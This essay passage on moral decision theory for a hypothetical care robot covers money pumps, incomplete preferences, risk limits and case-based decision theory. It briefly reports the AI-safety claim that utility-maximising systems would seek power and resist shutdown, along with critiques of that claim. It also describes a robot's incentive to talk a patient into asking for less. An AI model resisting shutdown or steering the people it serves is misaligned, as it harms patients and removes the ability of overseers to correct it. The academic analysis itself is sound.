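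Peterson also considers the question irrelevant, since nobody has to assign utilities to use his method. Of the four senses of "grounded in", his reply concerns specification and computation, while the critic's theorem concerns description. The proof supports him, since it derives the utilities from a ranking that must already exist. Designers would still have to supply the cases, similarity ratings and paradigms, because the critic can't write a utility function that mimics the robot's treatment of the heart patient without first finding out what the robot does.

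Peterson is right that designers needn't care whether the robot's choices fit a utility function, but an auditor may have good reason to. If they do fit one, she could use them to estimate the robot's trade-offs. She might discover that the robot reveals a secret to save six tasks but not to save five, which nobody at the hospital intended.

### What a utility description leaves out

If the heart patient asks why the robot told her doctor, answering "because that option ranked higher" doesn't explain what made it rank higher. Dietrich and List propose to explain such rankings by representing a moral theory as a "reasons structure", which specifies which properties matter in each context and which sets of properties outweigh which others.

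Let [K] be the options available in context K, and let N(x, K) be the morally relevant properties that option x has there. If S ⊵ T means that the set of properties S weighs at least as much as the set T, the permitted options are

R(K) = {x ∈ [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y ∈ [K]}

A property can belong to the option itself (a meal is vegetarian), to the context (the menu has at least two dishes), or to the relation between them (a dish is the most calorific on one menu but not on another). "Follows the principle that governs this case" is a relational property. Silence has it in the two-option situation, and telling the doctor has it once the ambulance is available. If the care robot considers only that property, its choice changes although its reasons structure stays the same.

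A ranking of reasons can also explain the cycle in Temkin's example. Dietrich and List give the cure for the terminal illness a welfare value of 5,000, help for the 10,000 people a value of 10,000, and help for the billions a value of 15,000. They add the property "disrespectful", which applies to helping the billions only when the dying person could be saved instead. They rank higher welfare above lower, except that 15,000 with disrespect ranks below all three welfare values without it. This ranking of properties is transitive, yet it produces all three pairwise judgments in the cycle. When all three options are available, it puts helping the 10,000 first.

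Different reasons can also produce the same verdicts. Dietrich and List compare this to the problem in science that two theories can fit all the same observations. One reviewer might approve of silence about the sleeping tablets because the patient was competent, and another because the danger was small. If the competent patients on file are also the ones in little danger, the same utility function fits both reviewers' verdicts. If the hospital then discovered that its test of competence was unreliable, it would have to review every verdict that relied on competence but not those that relied on low danger, and it couldn't use a list of utilities to distinguish them.

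The reason-based approach has its own triviality problem. Dietrich and List acknowledge that if "being this option in this context" may count as a relevant property, any set of verdicts, however arbitrary, has a reasons structure. The approach is informative only if somebody first decides which properties could matter morally. The patient could also learn a good deal from a utility function defined over a well-chosen list of properties.

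Peterson's map explains the decision to the patient only somewhat better than a bare utility function does. It can show her which principle governed her case and which paradigm case was nearest, but the distance between the two cases doesn't show what made them alike. In Horty's model, a precedent includes the reason the ethics board gave, so the robot can tell her that the board ranked danger to life above her competence and her request for secrecy.

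## Whether a machine without a utility function must choose incoherently

If no utility function fits a case-based robot's choices, a critic can say that the robot chooses incoherently, and that anyone who notices can make it pay for something it already had. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump, and some of them think it shows that a rational agent must maximise expected utility.

### The four axioms

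The argument relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. A guaranteed outcome also counts as a lottery. The theorem has four axioms, and a care robot that works from cases or norms could violate any of them.

| Axiom | What it requires | How the care robot could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, at least one ranks at least as high as the other | Its precedents don't settle whether danger outweighs competence, so it has no ranking of silence and telling the doctor |
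| Transitivity | If X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z | It judges options in pairs, and the verdicts form a circle |
| Independence | If X ranks above Y, a chance of X (and otherwise Z) ranks above the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z) | It ranks silence above telling the doctor, but reverses this if the pharmacy may tell the doctor anyway |
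| Continuity | If X ranks above Y and Y above Z, a gamble between X and Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and loses to Y when Z is likely enough | It gives secrecy absolute priority, so it refuses every gamble that might reveal a secret |

In the example for independence, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the pharmacy will report the missed doses whatever the robot does. Reviewers may feel that the secret is already half lost and place the case nearer to precaution. But the robot's choice makes a difference only if the pharmacy stays silent, and then the robot ranks silence higher.

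A machine's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that lottery X ranks at least as high as lottery Y exactly when

Σ u(o) p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) p_Y(o)

Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X, and the sums run over all outcomes. These utilities are cardinal, unlike the numbers that represent a ranking without risk.

The theorem doesn't imply that a machine ought to satisfy the axioms, or that it will be harmed if it doesn't. The critic needs money-pump arguments to show either of these.

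### A circle of verdicts

The heart patient asked the robot not to tell her doctor, but she said nothing about her relatives. On the hospital's map, a choice between silence and the doctor therefore resembles cases about confidences, while the other two pairs resemble cases about danger. Precaution favours the doctor over a relative, because a doctor can treat her, and a relative over silence, because a relative can watch for symptoms. The map has two prototypes for each principle, at (1, 4) and (2, 5) for autonomy and at (4, 2) and (5, 1) for precaution. With invented positions for the three pairs, the nearest prototypes give these verdicts:

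| Pair of options | Position | Nearest autonomy prototype | Nearest precaution prototype | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence or doctor | (2, 3) | (1, 4), distance 1.41 | (4, 2), distance 2.24 | Silence |
| Doctor or relative | (4, 3) | (2, 5), distance 2.83 | (4, 2), distance 1.00 | Doctor |
| Relative or silence | (3, 2) | (1, 4), distance 2.83 | (4, 2), distance 1.00 | Relative |

So silence beats the doctor, the doctor beats a relative, and a relative beats silence.

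A panel can produce the same circle without any map, even if each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose one of three reviewers ranks silence first, the doctor second and a relative third. The second reviewer ranks the doctor first, then a relative, then silence, and the third ranks a relative first, then silence, then the doctor. Each of the three verdicts in the table then wins by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem with majority voting in 1785.

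Suppose the robot plans to keep quiet, and a software supplier charges one euro for each change of plan. The robot prefers to keep its money, but one euro is too little to change any of the three verdicts. The supplier suggests telling a relative instead, and the robot pays. The supplier then suggests telling the doctor, and the robot pays again. When the supplier suggests keeping quiet, the robot pays a third time. It has now returned to its original plan with three euros less, and the supplier can repeat the same offers.

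*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a 1955 version of the money pump, in which a dean sells a professor three changes of contract for $20 each. The third change returns the professor to the original contract, $60 poorer.

1. Someone will offer the robot such trades.
2. The robot will accept them, because it judges each choice by itself and doesn't look ahead.
3. Only a machine that satisfies all four axioms, and therefore maximises expected utility, is safe from such losses.
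4. Being open to such losses is a moral defect.
5. So a machine that makes moral choices ought to maximise expected utility.

### Will anyone offer the trades?

Gustafsson's argument doesn't require anyone to actually offer the trades. He thinks an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on which situations it happens to meet, so a merely possible money pump is enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational. But a hospital that wants to predict what its robot will lose has to ask how likely the trades are, and in this example they are unlikely. The robot can't undo telling a relative something, so an exploiter can only offer to swap one plan for another before the robot speaks.

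But a circle can do harm without any payments. Suppose the robot's software compares two options and then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with silence and telling the doctor, silence wins but then loses to telling the relative. If it starts with telling the doctor and telling the relative, the doctor wins but then loses to silence. If it starts with telling the relative and silence, the relative wins but then loses to the doctor. The outcome then depends on the order in which a programmer happened to list the options, and a daughter who knew this could get the result she wanted by raising them in the right order.

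### Looking ahead

The supplier's scheme fails if the robot knows all the offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one. It can predict that, once it planned to tell the doctor, it would pay to return to silence. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to silence at a cost of three euros, which it ranks below telling a relative at a cost of one. So the robot accepts the first offer and refuses the second. It ends up telling a relative, which it ranks above silence, and hasn't paid for anything it could have kept for free.

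Gustafsson describes another scheme, developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, that works on agents who look ahead. The robot again starts with a plan to keep quiet. The supplier offers to settle the matter for one euro, with the robot keeping quiet. If the robot refuses, the supplier will offer a free switch to telling the doctor. If it refuses that too, the supplier will offer a free switch to telling a relative.

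The robot would accept the last offer because it prefers telling a relative to staying silent. The middle offer is therefore a choice between telling the doctor and telling a relative, and the robot would choose the doctor. That makes the first offer a choice between paying a euro for silence and telling the doctor. The robot pays the euro, although it could have stayed silent for free by refusing all three offers. By adding earlier and more expensive rounds, the supplier can make the robot pay any amount.

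Gustafsson rejects all six versions he considers of the obvious defence, which is to adopt a plan of refusing every offer and stick to it. If the robot sticks to the plan while still ranking a relative above silence, it acts against its own preference when it chooses, which he thinks is irrational. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, this implies that the old ones were faulty. If it makes itself unable to accept the offers, it uses an option that the original problem didn't contain.

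These are good defenses of his conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational. They matter less to a hospital, which can give its robot the missing option. A robot that cannot accept the supplier's offers won't lose any euros, whether or not its preferences are irrational.

The designers could also deny that the verdicts form a circle. If the robot must tell either a relative or the doctor, it has to break a confidence whichever it chooses, but if it can stay silent, it can avoid the breach. If that difference matters morally, "tell the doctor" describes two different options, and the robot can rank them differently without inconsistency. In the supplier's scheme silence is always available, so every disclosure is avoidable. The robot can then avoid a circle by ranking telling a relative first, staying silent second and telling the doctor last.

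Gustafsson allows redescriptions of this kind only if it isn't irrational to care about the difference between the outcomes they distinguish. Without some such limit, any sequence of choices could pass as consistent, just as a utility function defined over options and their contexts can fit any choices. An avoidable betrayal plausibly meets this condition, but "telling the doctor on a map that put this pair at (4, 3)" does not.

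### Gaps instead of circles

Many writers on AI safety assume that "coherence theorems" show that any agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. These writers infer that advanced AI systems will be utility maximisers, and will probably seek power and resist being shut down.

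In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems people cite and found that none of them shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, grants that the term "coherence theorems" may have been unfortunate, then makes the underlying claim more precise and proves it false in general.

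Thornley concentrates on completeness, which fails when an agent has a gap between two options, meaning that it ranks neither at least as high as the other. This differs from a tie, because a small improvement to one option breaks a tie but may not close a gap. In his example, somebody who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album probably still can't if the egg comes with a dollar. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the tests needn't reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the ranking is complete.

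Before the hospital's ethics board decided the heart patient's case, the robot's preferences did not rank silence against telling the doctor. Suppose the supplier offers it a free switch from silence to telling the doctor, then a switch back to silence for a euro. The robot may accept both offers, since neither new plan ranks below the one it replaces, and it would then be back at silence, a euro poorer. But its preferences don't require it to accept either offer.

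To rule out the loss, Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option that ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up free silence, the robot would refuse silence for a euro and tell the doctor. He also shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it reasons backwards. Suppose the robot turns down silence and then has to choose between P and Q. Because it reasons backwards, it would have turned down silence only if at least one of them didn't rank below silence. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if P ranked below silence, and was therefore excluded, while Q ranked below P. But then, by transitivity, Q would rank below silence too, so the robot wouldn't have turned silence down.

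Gustafsson had already built a money pump for gaps that leaves the agent no choice, given a principle of precaution. The principle forbids a step that might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better. The supplier's offers would run as follows, each one following only if the robot refuses the one before:

- silence for one euro
- silence for two euros
- telling the doctor, free
- a final choice between silence, free, and telling the doctor for one euro

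At the end, the robot might choose either option, because a difference of one euro doesn't make either rank above the other. If it refused the free switch to the doctor, it would therefore risk paying a euro for the same switch, with no chance of an outcome it ranks higher, so it would accept. It would then get the two-euro offer, where it might choose either silence for two euros or telling the doctor. Refusing the one-euro offer thus risks paying two euros for silence, again with no chance of an outcome that ranks higher. The precautionary robot therefore accepts that offer and pays one euro for silence it could have had for nothing.

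Thornley's rule stops this scheme. A robot that has refused to pay one euro to stay silent won't later pay two, and a robot that has refused to tell the doctor for free won't later pay to do it. The robot can therefore decline every offer that requires payment without risking a worse choice later.

Gustafsson and Thornley therefore disagree about whether the past may matter. Gustafsson holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, so an option it turned down earlier is a sunk cost and can't be a reason to refuse anything now. But a rule that takes account of the past protects agents with incomplete preferences without making them act against those preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this counts against Gustafsson's principle and supports the many decision theorists who don't regard completeness as a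 requirement of rationality.

Their position seems the better one for a machine, because the designer chooses the robot's whole policy in advance, and a policy that includes a short memory of refused offers does better than one without. The principle that the past doesn't matter has some appeal for a person who wonders why she should honour a plan that no longer serves her.

### Does the gap survive?

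Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a formal rule meant to ensure that agents with incomplete preferences never accept a sure loss or forgo a sure gain. A commenter on the post raises the harder objection that the agent somehow picks one of its permissible plans when someone switches it on, and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete. Another post, *Why Not Subagents*, argues more generally that a strategy which is never dominated amounts to maximising a utility function.

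Thornley replies that the post considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which the agent has several utility functions and refuses any trade that one of them ranks as a loss. Such an agent misses sure gains. If the supplier offered a free switch to the doctor, then a switch back to silence with a euro's refund, a robot with one utility function for privacy and another for safety would refuse the first switch and never get the refund. An agent that looks ahead and remembers doesn't have to choose this way.

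The commenter's objection is stronger. Once the robot has settled on silence for the heart patient, an observer may be unable to distinguish it from a robot that ranked silence higher all along. Before that point, though, a robot that ranked silence above disclosure would have a reason to steer the patient away from changing her mind, and a robot with a gap would not. The gap also reopens with the next patient, unless the designers count the robot's own choices as precedents.

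### What the other axioms need

Gustafsson uses completeness as a premise in his money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity, so if completeness isn't required, those arguments fail as he states them. His argument against cyclic preferences doesn't use completeness, however, and Thornley's proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive. So a robot whose verdicts leave some options unranked has a good defence, but that defence doesn't cover a robot whose verdicts are cyclic.

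For continuity, Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. He notes that an agent can satisfy the other three axioms, violate continuity and still be safe from sure loss. His example is a rule that compares lotteries by their worst outcomes first and uses better outcomes only to break ties. A care robot that gives secrecy absolute priority is similar. Someone could extract a fixed payment from it in return for an arbitrarily small reduction in the chance of a leak. Gustafsson calls that fanatical, and a hospital might agree, but the robot does get a lower risk of a leak in return. The premise that only expected utility maximisers are safe from sure loss is therefore false on his own account.

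*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) extends money pumps to agents with complete and transitive preferences who dislike ambiguity, meaning evidence that doesn't settle how likely an outcome is. In one example, a patient must choose among a well-studied procedure with a 50 percent chance of success and two new ones. Nobody knows how likely either new procedure is to work, but exactly one of them would. Many people would prefer the studied procedure to each of the new ones. A hospital could easily write that preference into a norm for its robot.

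The proof uses two propositions, H with clear evidence and U with ambiguous evidence. The agent prefers betting on H to betting on U, and betting against H to betting against U. Suppose it will learn whether H and U have the same truth value. If they do, the two bets in each pair pay the same, so neither preference survives. If they don't, a bet on H wins exactly when a bet against U wins. If the agent still prefers betting on H to betting on U, it must then prefer betting against U to betting against H, which reverses its other preference. So at least one of the two preferences will disappear or reverse whatever the agent learns, and the agent knows this beforehand. Elga and Gustafsson show that an exploiter can use such a preference to make the agent pay for something it could have kept for free.

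This is a serious problem for norms that require a robot to avoid poorly understood options. The argument doesn't assume that the agent expects to choose rationally after an irrational choice, and it assumes very little about how the agent deals with uncertainty. It does assume complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to a robot that leaves ambiguous options unranked.

### Is being exploitable a moral defect?

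A robot that loses three euros of a hospital's money has wasted something that could have helped patients. That loss is real, but a slow battery can cause the same kind of loss. Gustafsson doesn't claim more than this, since he aims to show that certain preferences are irrational, not that they have bad effects.

A machine can satisfy the axioms without being decent. A robot that maximised the expected number of secrets it revealed would satisfy all four, and no supplier could money-pump it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that expected utility theory covers how an agent should pursue its preferences and requires them to be consistent, but doesn't settle whether they are acceptable, such as how much animals' lives should count.

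Circular preferences should still worry an ethics board, even if nobody exploits them for money, because they can lead the robot to treat like cases differently. It might reveal one patient's secret and keep another's only because the software compared the options in a different order.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also dispute that expected utility is a useful standard for machines in practice. For many utility functions, computing choices that obey the axioms would take too long, so real systems only approximate them. The standard is also little help in predicting what a machine will do, because even a machine that does nothing maximises some utility function. And where people haven't decided how two goods compare, a machine with complete preferences will still push them towards one.

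They would rather have machines with complete preferences only within a task. It isn't enough to give the machine a different reward function for each context. Suppose the care robot's reward R(s, c) depends on the state s and on the patient's current instructions c, and its utility is the total over time:

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ)

The robot then gains from instructions that are easy to satisfy, so it has an incentive to talk the heart patient into asking for less. To avoid this, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the robot should fully rank courses of events that share a sequence of instructions, and leave those with different sequences unranked against each other. It would then work hard at whatever the patient asked and have no reason to influence what she asked for. This proposal uses gaps deliberately and depends on them surviving in the way Thornley and Petersen hope. The paper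 concedes that nobody yet knows how to engineer such gaps at scale.

Their larger proposal is to align a machine with the normative standards that suit its social role, rather than with anyone's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate these standards. For a care robot, patients, families, nurses and doctors would agree on what a good home-care aide may report and to whom. A general-purpose assistant would be held to an ideal of a good assistant. They want many systems with different standards, not one system that serves the combined preferences of humanity.

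This proposal fits case-based methods well, since a profession's standards usually include its precedents. It doesn't exclude utilities, because people are often willing to trade off values within a single role, and a local utility function can represent those trade-offs. But negotiation doesn't guarantee consistency, since the three reviewers whose votes formed a circle could all have been negotiating in good faith about the role of an aide. It doesn't guarantee justice either, since doctors' role once included hiding bad diagnoses.

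In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism of preferences, arguing that a preference ordering cannot show that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another ranks them the other way, the ordering makes their disagreement look like a difference in taste, even though each side has arguments the other could answer. They argue that values written as plain text for a language model to interpret lack structure in a similar way. They propose replacing both with "thick" models that represent how values and norms support one another, but acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical. A file of precedents with stated reasons already has a little of this structure.

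### What a designer can do about circles

The hospital can look for circles before it switches the robot on. If the robot gives a definite verdict on every pair of options, any longer circle means there is also a circle of three, so it is enough to check groups of three. With ten options there are 45 verdicts and 120 groups of three, which a computer can check instantly. If some pairs are tied or unranked, the computer has to search for longer circles as well.

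Horty's consistency test does not rule out circular rankings, because it checks only whether any two reasons outrank each other. Suppose the cases on file rank competence above repetition, repetition above harm from disclosure, harm from disclosure above danger, and danger above competence. No two of these rankings contradict each other, so the cases pass the test even though the four rankings together form a circle.

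When the program finds a circle of preferences, the board should decide how to break it. If the program decided, it could discard the verdict with the smallest margin on the map. For the heart patient, that is the preference for silence over the doctor, where the distances to the two nearest prototypes differ by 0.82, compared with 1.83 for each of the other two pairs. The robot would then rank the doctor first, even though involving the doctor is the one thing she asked it not to do.

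A second approach is to judge all the options together. Reviewers would place the choice between silence, the doctor and a relative on the map once, and the robot would never compare pairs, so the order of comparison would not matter. This takes more work, because ten options form 1,013 sets of two or more. The verdicts on different sets may still conflict, as they did when the chance to call an ambulance reversed the robot's choice. Judging the options together also protects against a supplier who makes offers one at a time only if the robot treats everything it could still end up with as one set and then keeps to its choice.

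The designers can get that persistence from Thornley's rule, even though his guarantee doesn't cover circles. In the scheme that defeated foresight, a robot with this rule can refuse to pay a euro for silence. It then can't switch to the doctor, which ranks below the silence it just refused, or to a relative, which ranks below the doctor, so it stays silent without paying. But at the last step it acts against its own verdict that a relative beats silence. With other sequences of offers, the rule can exclude every option. A robot that has turned down both telling a relative and paying a euro for silence, and must then choose between free silence and the doctor, is allowed neither. The designers need a default for such cases, such as asking a nurse.

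## Risk, uncertain facts and conflicting principles

The reviewers who judged the two nurses knew that one patient was competent and the other was in danger. A care robot often has to act before it knows such things, and verdicts on cases where the facts were known can then mislead it.

The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the standard example in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* opens with it. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe A. But a file of cases with known facts would never recommend A, because the right drug in those cases is whichever of B and C is the cure. Expected utility handles the case easily.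 With utilities of 100 for a cure, 90 for relief and −100 for death, and even odds between B and C, drug A scores 90 and the others score 0.

Peterson could reply that the uncertainty is a fact about the case. Reviewers can judge a case in which one of two drugs will kill, and they will choose drug A instead. This works for Jill, but probabilities vary continuously. The care robot would need verdicts for a 2 percent chance of a heart crisis, a 5 percent chance, a 10 percent chance and so on, and few people can say how morally similar a 4 percent risk is to a 6 percent one. A norm can also include a probability, for example by forbidding any action with more than a 5 percent chance of revealing a secret, but such limits have their own problem.

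### Two acceptable risks that add up

Jackson and Michael Smith set out the problem in 2006 with a story about two skiers. Each is about to start an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. Under the marksman's moral theory, she must kill deliberate attackers to defend others, but must never kill anyone who endangers people innocently. Suppose she thinks each skier independently has a 3 percent chance of being innocent, and her theory allows up to a 5 percent risk of killing an innocent person.

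Each shot passes the test. But the chance that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is

1 − (1 − 0.03)² = 2 × 0.03 − 0.03² = 0.0591,

or 5.91 percent, so the two shots together fail it. She may shoot the first skier and she may shoot the second, but she may not shoot both. She could try judging each shot separately and ignoring the total. Jackson and Smith then suppose that she is skilled enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. That is a single act with a 5.91 percent risk, so her theory forbids it, though it allows the same two killings with two bullets.

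A care robot would face a more ordinary version of the problem. Suppose each text message it sends about a patient's medicine has a 3 percent chance of being seen by someone else in the house. Each message is within a 5 percent risk limit, but after a hundred messages the chance of at least one leak is about 95 percent. To keep the total risk below 5 percent, the hospital would have to limit the risk per message to about 0.05 percent, and a manufacturer with robots in ten thousand homes would need a far lower limit.

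In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that the alternatives to a limit are no better. A theory that forbids any risk of breaking an absolute rule forbids nearly everything, since almost any action might break some forgotten promise. A theory that forbids only actions that are certain to break the rule forbids almost nothing. A limit between these extremes violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if you may do A whether or not you do B, and may do B whether or not you do A, then you may do both. He applies this argument to Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong knowingly to punish an innocent person. Everyone who sets up courts that convict on less than certainty knows that those courts will punish some innocent people.

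### Replies from deontological decision theory

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Several have tried to extend this view to risky choices.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) apply the limit to each person separately. Neither skier faces more than a 3 percent risk of wrongful death, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. But the original problem would return with two messages about the same heart patient. Huemer adds that the proposal favours spreading risk over many people. A hospital could expose each of a thousand patients to a 4.9 percent risk of a leak, and expect 49 leaks, but could not expose one patient to a 5.1 percent risk.

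A limit also needs a justification. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, bases one on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of moral and practical merit, and more likely to reach some level. In his example, somebody has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If he promised, painting fulfils an absolute duty and going to the game breaks it. If he didn't, the game is somewhat better. Let p be the probability that he promised. Painting has probability p of being at least as good as going to the game when he made no promise, and going has probability 1 − p of being that good. So painting dominates exactly when p is at least 50 percent.

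This limit is principled but lax. Tarsney agrees that a judge shouldn't sentence someone with a 49 percent chance of being innocent, and he offers 50 percent only as the least caution that any deontologist must accept. For the skiers, he says the marksman makes two choices even if she carries them out with one bullet, so each must meet the limit separately. By the same reasoning, a robot that sends a hundred messages with one command makes a hundred choices, provided it could have sent them individually. But if the marksman could only shoot both skiers or neither, she would face one choice, and the total risk would count. Tarsney admits that this difference is extremely counterintuitive.

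Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, answer the critics with orthodox expected utility theory. They cap the total value of lesser goods, as the earlier formula for secrets and tasks did, and make a serious wrong bad enough to outweigh that maximum. Suppose the total value of a robot's chores can approach 100 but never reach it, and betraying a confidence is worth −1,000. Enough chores can then justify a risk of betrayal of just under 10 percent, but never a certain betrayal.

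The ceiling also removes the skiers' paradox. Suppose killing an innocent skier has a value of −1,000, so a 3 percent risk of doing so counts as −30. If the first rescue is worth 40, the marksman should shoot. If the ceiling makes a second rescue worth only 25 more, she should then stop. Huemer's principle doesn't apply, because the second shot is acceptable only if she hasn't fired the first, and the number of bullets makes no difference. The drawback is that the second group of ten people counts for less because somebody has already rescued the first. This is easier to accept for chores, since the fortieth bed made in a shift may well matter less than the first.

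In *Duty and Doubt*, Seth Lazar asks which parts of decision theory a deontologist should keep. He keeps the idea that we can compare how strongly reasons support an act in each possible situation. He also keeps the idea that a reason should count in proportion to the probability that it applies, so a 10 percent chance of betraying someone counts a tenth as much as a certain betrayal. He drops the axioms that economists use to justify expected utility, because he thinks deontologists have good grounds to reject some of them.

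Lazar also drops the rule that one must always maximise. He thinks a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from ten people onto two, and that a father may save his son from one trolley instead of saving ten strangers from another. But he doesn't think the father may divert a trolley onto two people to save his son. These judgments conflict if all reasons are weighed on a single scale, because saving the son would outweigh saving ten people, which would outweigh not killing two. Lazar concludes that reasons have two kinds of strength, one for justifying an act and one for requiring it.

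One of Lazar's rules permits an act if no alternative is better in expectation, or if every better alternative would either demand an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent or be better only because it benefits the agent. People need those exceptions, but they don't apply to a care robot with no interests of its own, so under this rule the robot must always take the act with the best expected balance of reasons. In effect it maximises an expected score, though the score can include a special duty not to betray its own patients. Lazar's other rule, which uses the two kinds of strength directly, would leave the robot more freedom. He thinks the subject is urgent for machines because engineers build them on decision theory, and he expects all future AI agents to be consequentialists unless that theory has a deontological version.

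Tarsney objects that an approach based on expectations gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. That may be right about moral theory, but a hospital has reason to accept the loss, because a rule that adds up expected wrongs gives the same answer however somebody divides the robot's conduct into acts. Under limits on risk, the answer can change with how somebody divides the acts, and also with how they divide the possibilities. Lazar imagines a firefighter who may ignore anything less than 1 percent likely, and who can split "the weather turns" into finer possibilities until he may ignore each of them. An engineer could do the same with "someone else reads the message" by listing the husband, the daughter and each of the neighbours separately.

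Two other proposals are meant to limit risk without relying on probability alone. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, measures one kind of risk by how abnormal an outcome would be, and lets people ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough. A husband reading a message over his wife's shoulder is not abnormal, so the robot would have to take that risk seriously even if it were rare. It could ignore the chance that a stray cosmic ray will change a digit in her phone number. Sven Ove Hansson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thinks it acceptable to expose someone to a risk if and only if the exposure belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Hansson's test suits a hospital well because it depends on whether patients as a group, including this one, gain from having robots that send messages. It helps less with decisions about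 particular messages.

A robot in use makes many risky choices, and Lazar says that moral philosophers still lack a theory of how to act rightly over a whole sequence of them.

### Scoring actions by how they turned out before

A machine can also deal with uncertainty by using both cases and numbers. In 1995 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory that they called case-based decision theory. Their decision-maker needs no probabilities and no list of everything that might happen. She remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem, the action somebody took and the result. She scores each available action a by the formula

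U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r)

where p is the present problem, q is a past problem in which somebody took action a, r is the result, s is the similarity between the two problems and u is the utility of the result. The sum runs over all the remembered cases in which somebody took that action, and she chooses the action with the highest score.

Suppose the care robot has three relevant cases on file.

| Action in the past case | Result | Utility | Similarity to the heart patient | Contribution |
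|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the doctor | The doctor adjusted the treatment in time | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Told the doctor | The patient stopped confiding in anyone | −10 | 0.2 | −2 |
| Kept quiet | The patient began taking her tablets again | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Telling the doctor scores 4 − 2 = 2 and silence scores 1.5, so the robot tells the doctor. If a reviewer raises the similarity between the heart patient and the patient who stopped confiding from 0.2 to 0.3, telling scores 4 − 3 = 1 and the robot keeps quiet, even though the utilities haven't changed. A small revision to a similarity rating can therefore matter as much as a revision to a utility, and most people would find the similarity revision harder to argue about.

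In expected utility theory, subtracting 2 from every utility changes no decision. Here it makes silence score higher than telling. The score for telling falls from 2 to 0, but the score for silence falls only from 1.5 to 0.5, because the cases of telling have a total similarity of 1.0 and the case of silence has only 0.5. The choice of zero therefore matters, and in this theory zero marks the result that the decision-maker regards as just satisfactory. An untried action also scores zero. If nobody has tried asking the patient again, the robot won't do so while any familiar action scores above zero, even if asking would be best.

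Gilboa and Schmeidler also considered a version that divides each score by the total similarity of the cases behind it. Telling then scores 2/1.0 = 2 and silence scores 1.5/0.5 = 3, which again reverses the choice. The original formula favours actions with a long record of acceptable results, whereas under the average a single lucky case counts as much as a hundred.

Their theory shows that reasoning from cases is compatible with using utilities. Few methods rely more heavily on cases, yet it still needs a utility for every recorded result to produce a score. Designers do have less work than usual, because they have to evaluate only the results that have actually happened rather than every possible outcome.

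Gilboa and Schmeidler's cases record what happened, whereas Peterson's and Horty's record what somebody judged right. If a nurse betrayed a patient's confidence for gossip and happened to save the patient's life, Gilboa and Schmeidler's method would count telling as a success. A hospital that used this method would have to include the betrayal in the result and score it, or filter out forbidden actions first. With a filter, it could use judged cases to decide which actions are permissible and remembered results to choose among them.

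### When principles clash

Suppose the robot knows all the facts, but the heart patient's case falls partly under autonomy and partly under precaution, as it did when the rule that paired the prototypes gave half of the pairings to each principle. Peterson's book on technology treats the five principles as final, meaning that no other principle can override them. According to Shrader-Frechette, he concludes that when two principles clash, every option is somewhat wrong. The agent may then choose among the options at random, as long as each conflicting principle receives due weight.

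This is part of a larger view, which Peterson has defended for over a decade, that rightness comes in degrees. Peterson published a book on it, *Ethics in the Gray Area*, in 2023, and has written articles arguing that nuclear power and abortion are neither right nor wrong.

In the heart patient's case, the robot could choose at random between staying silent and telling the doctor. If autonomy covered 70 percent of the pairings, a natural way to take both principles into account would be to stay silent with a probability of 70 percent. This has some appeal because a lottery lets both principles influence what happens across many patients, while a fixed rule for breaking ties would sacrifice the same principle every time. The claim that both options are somewhat wrong also allows for an apology to the patient, whichever option the robot takes.

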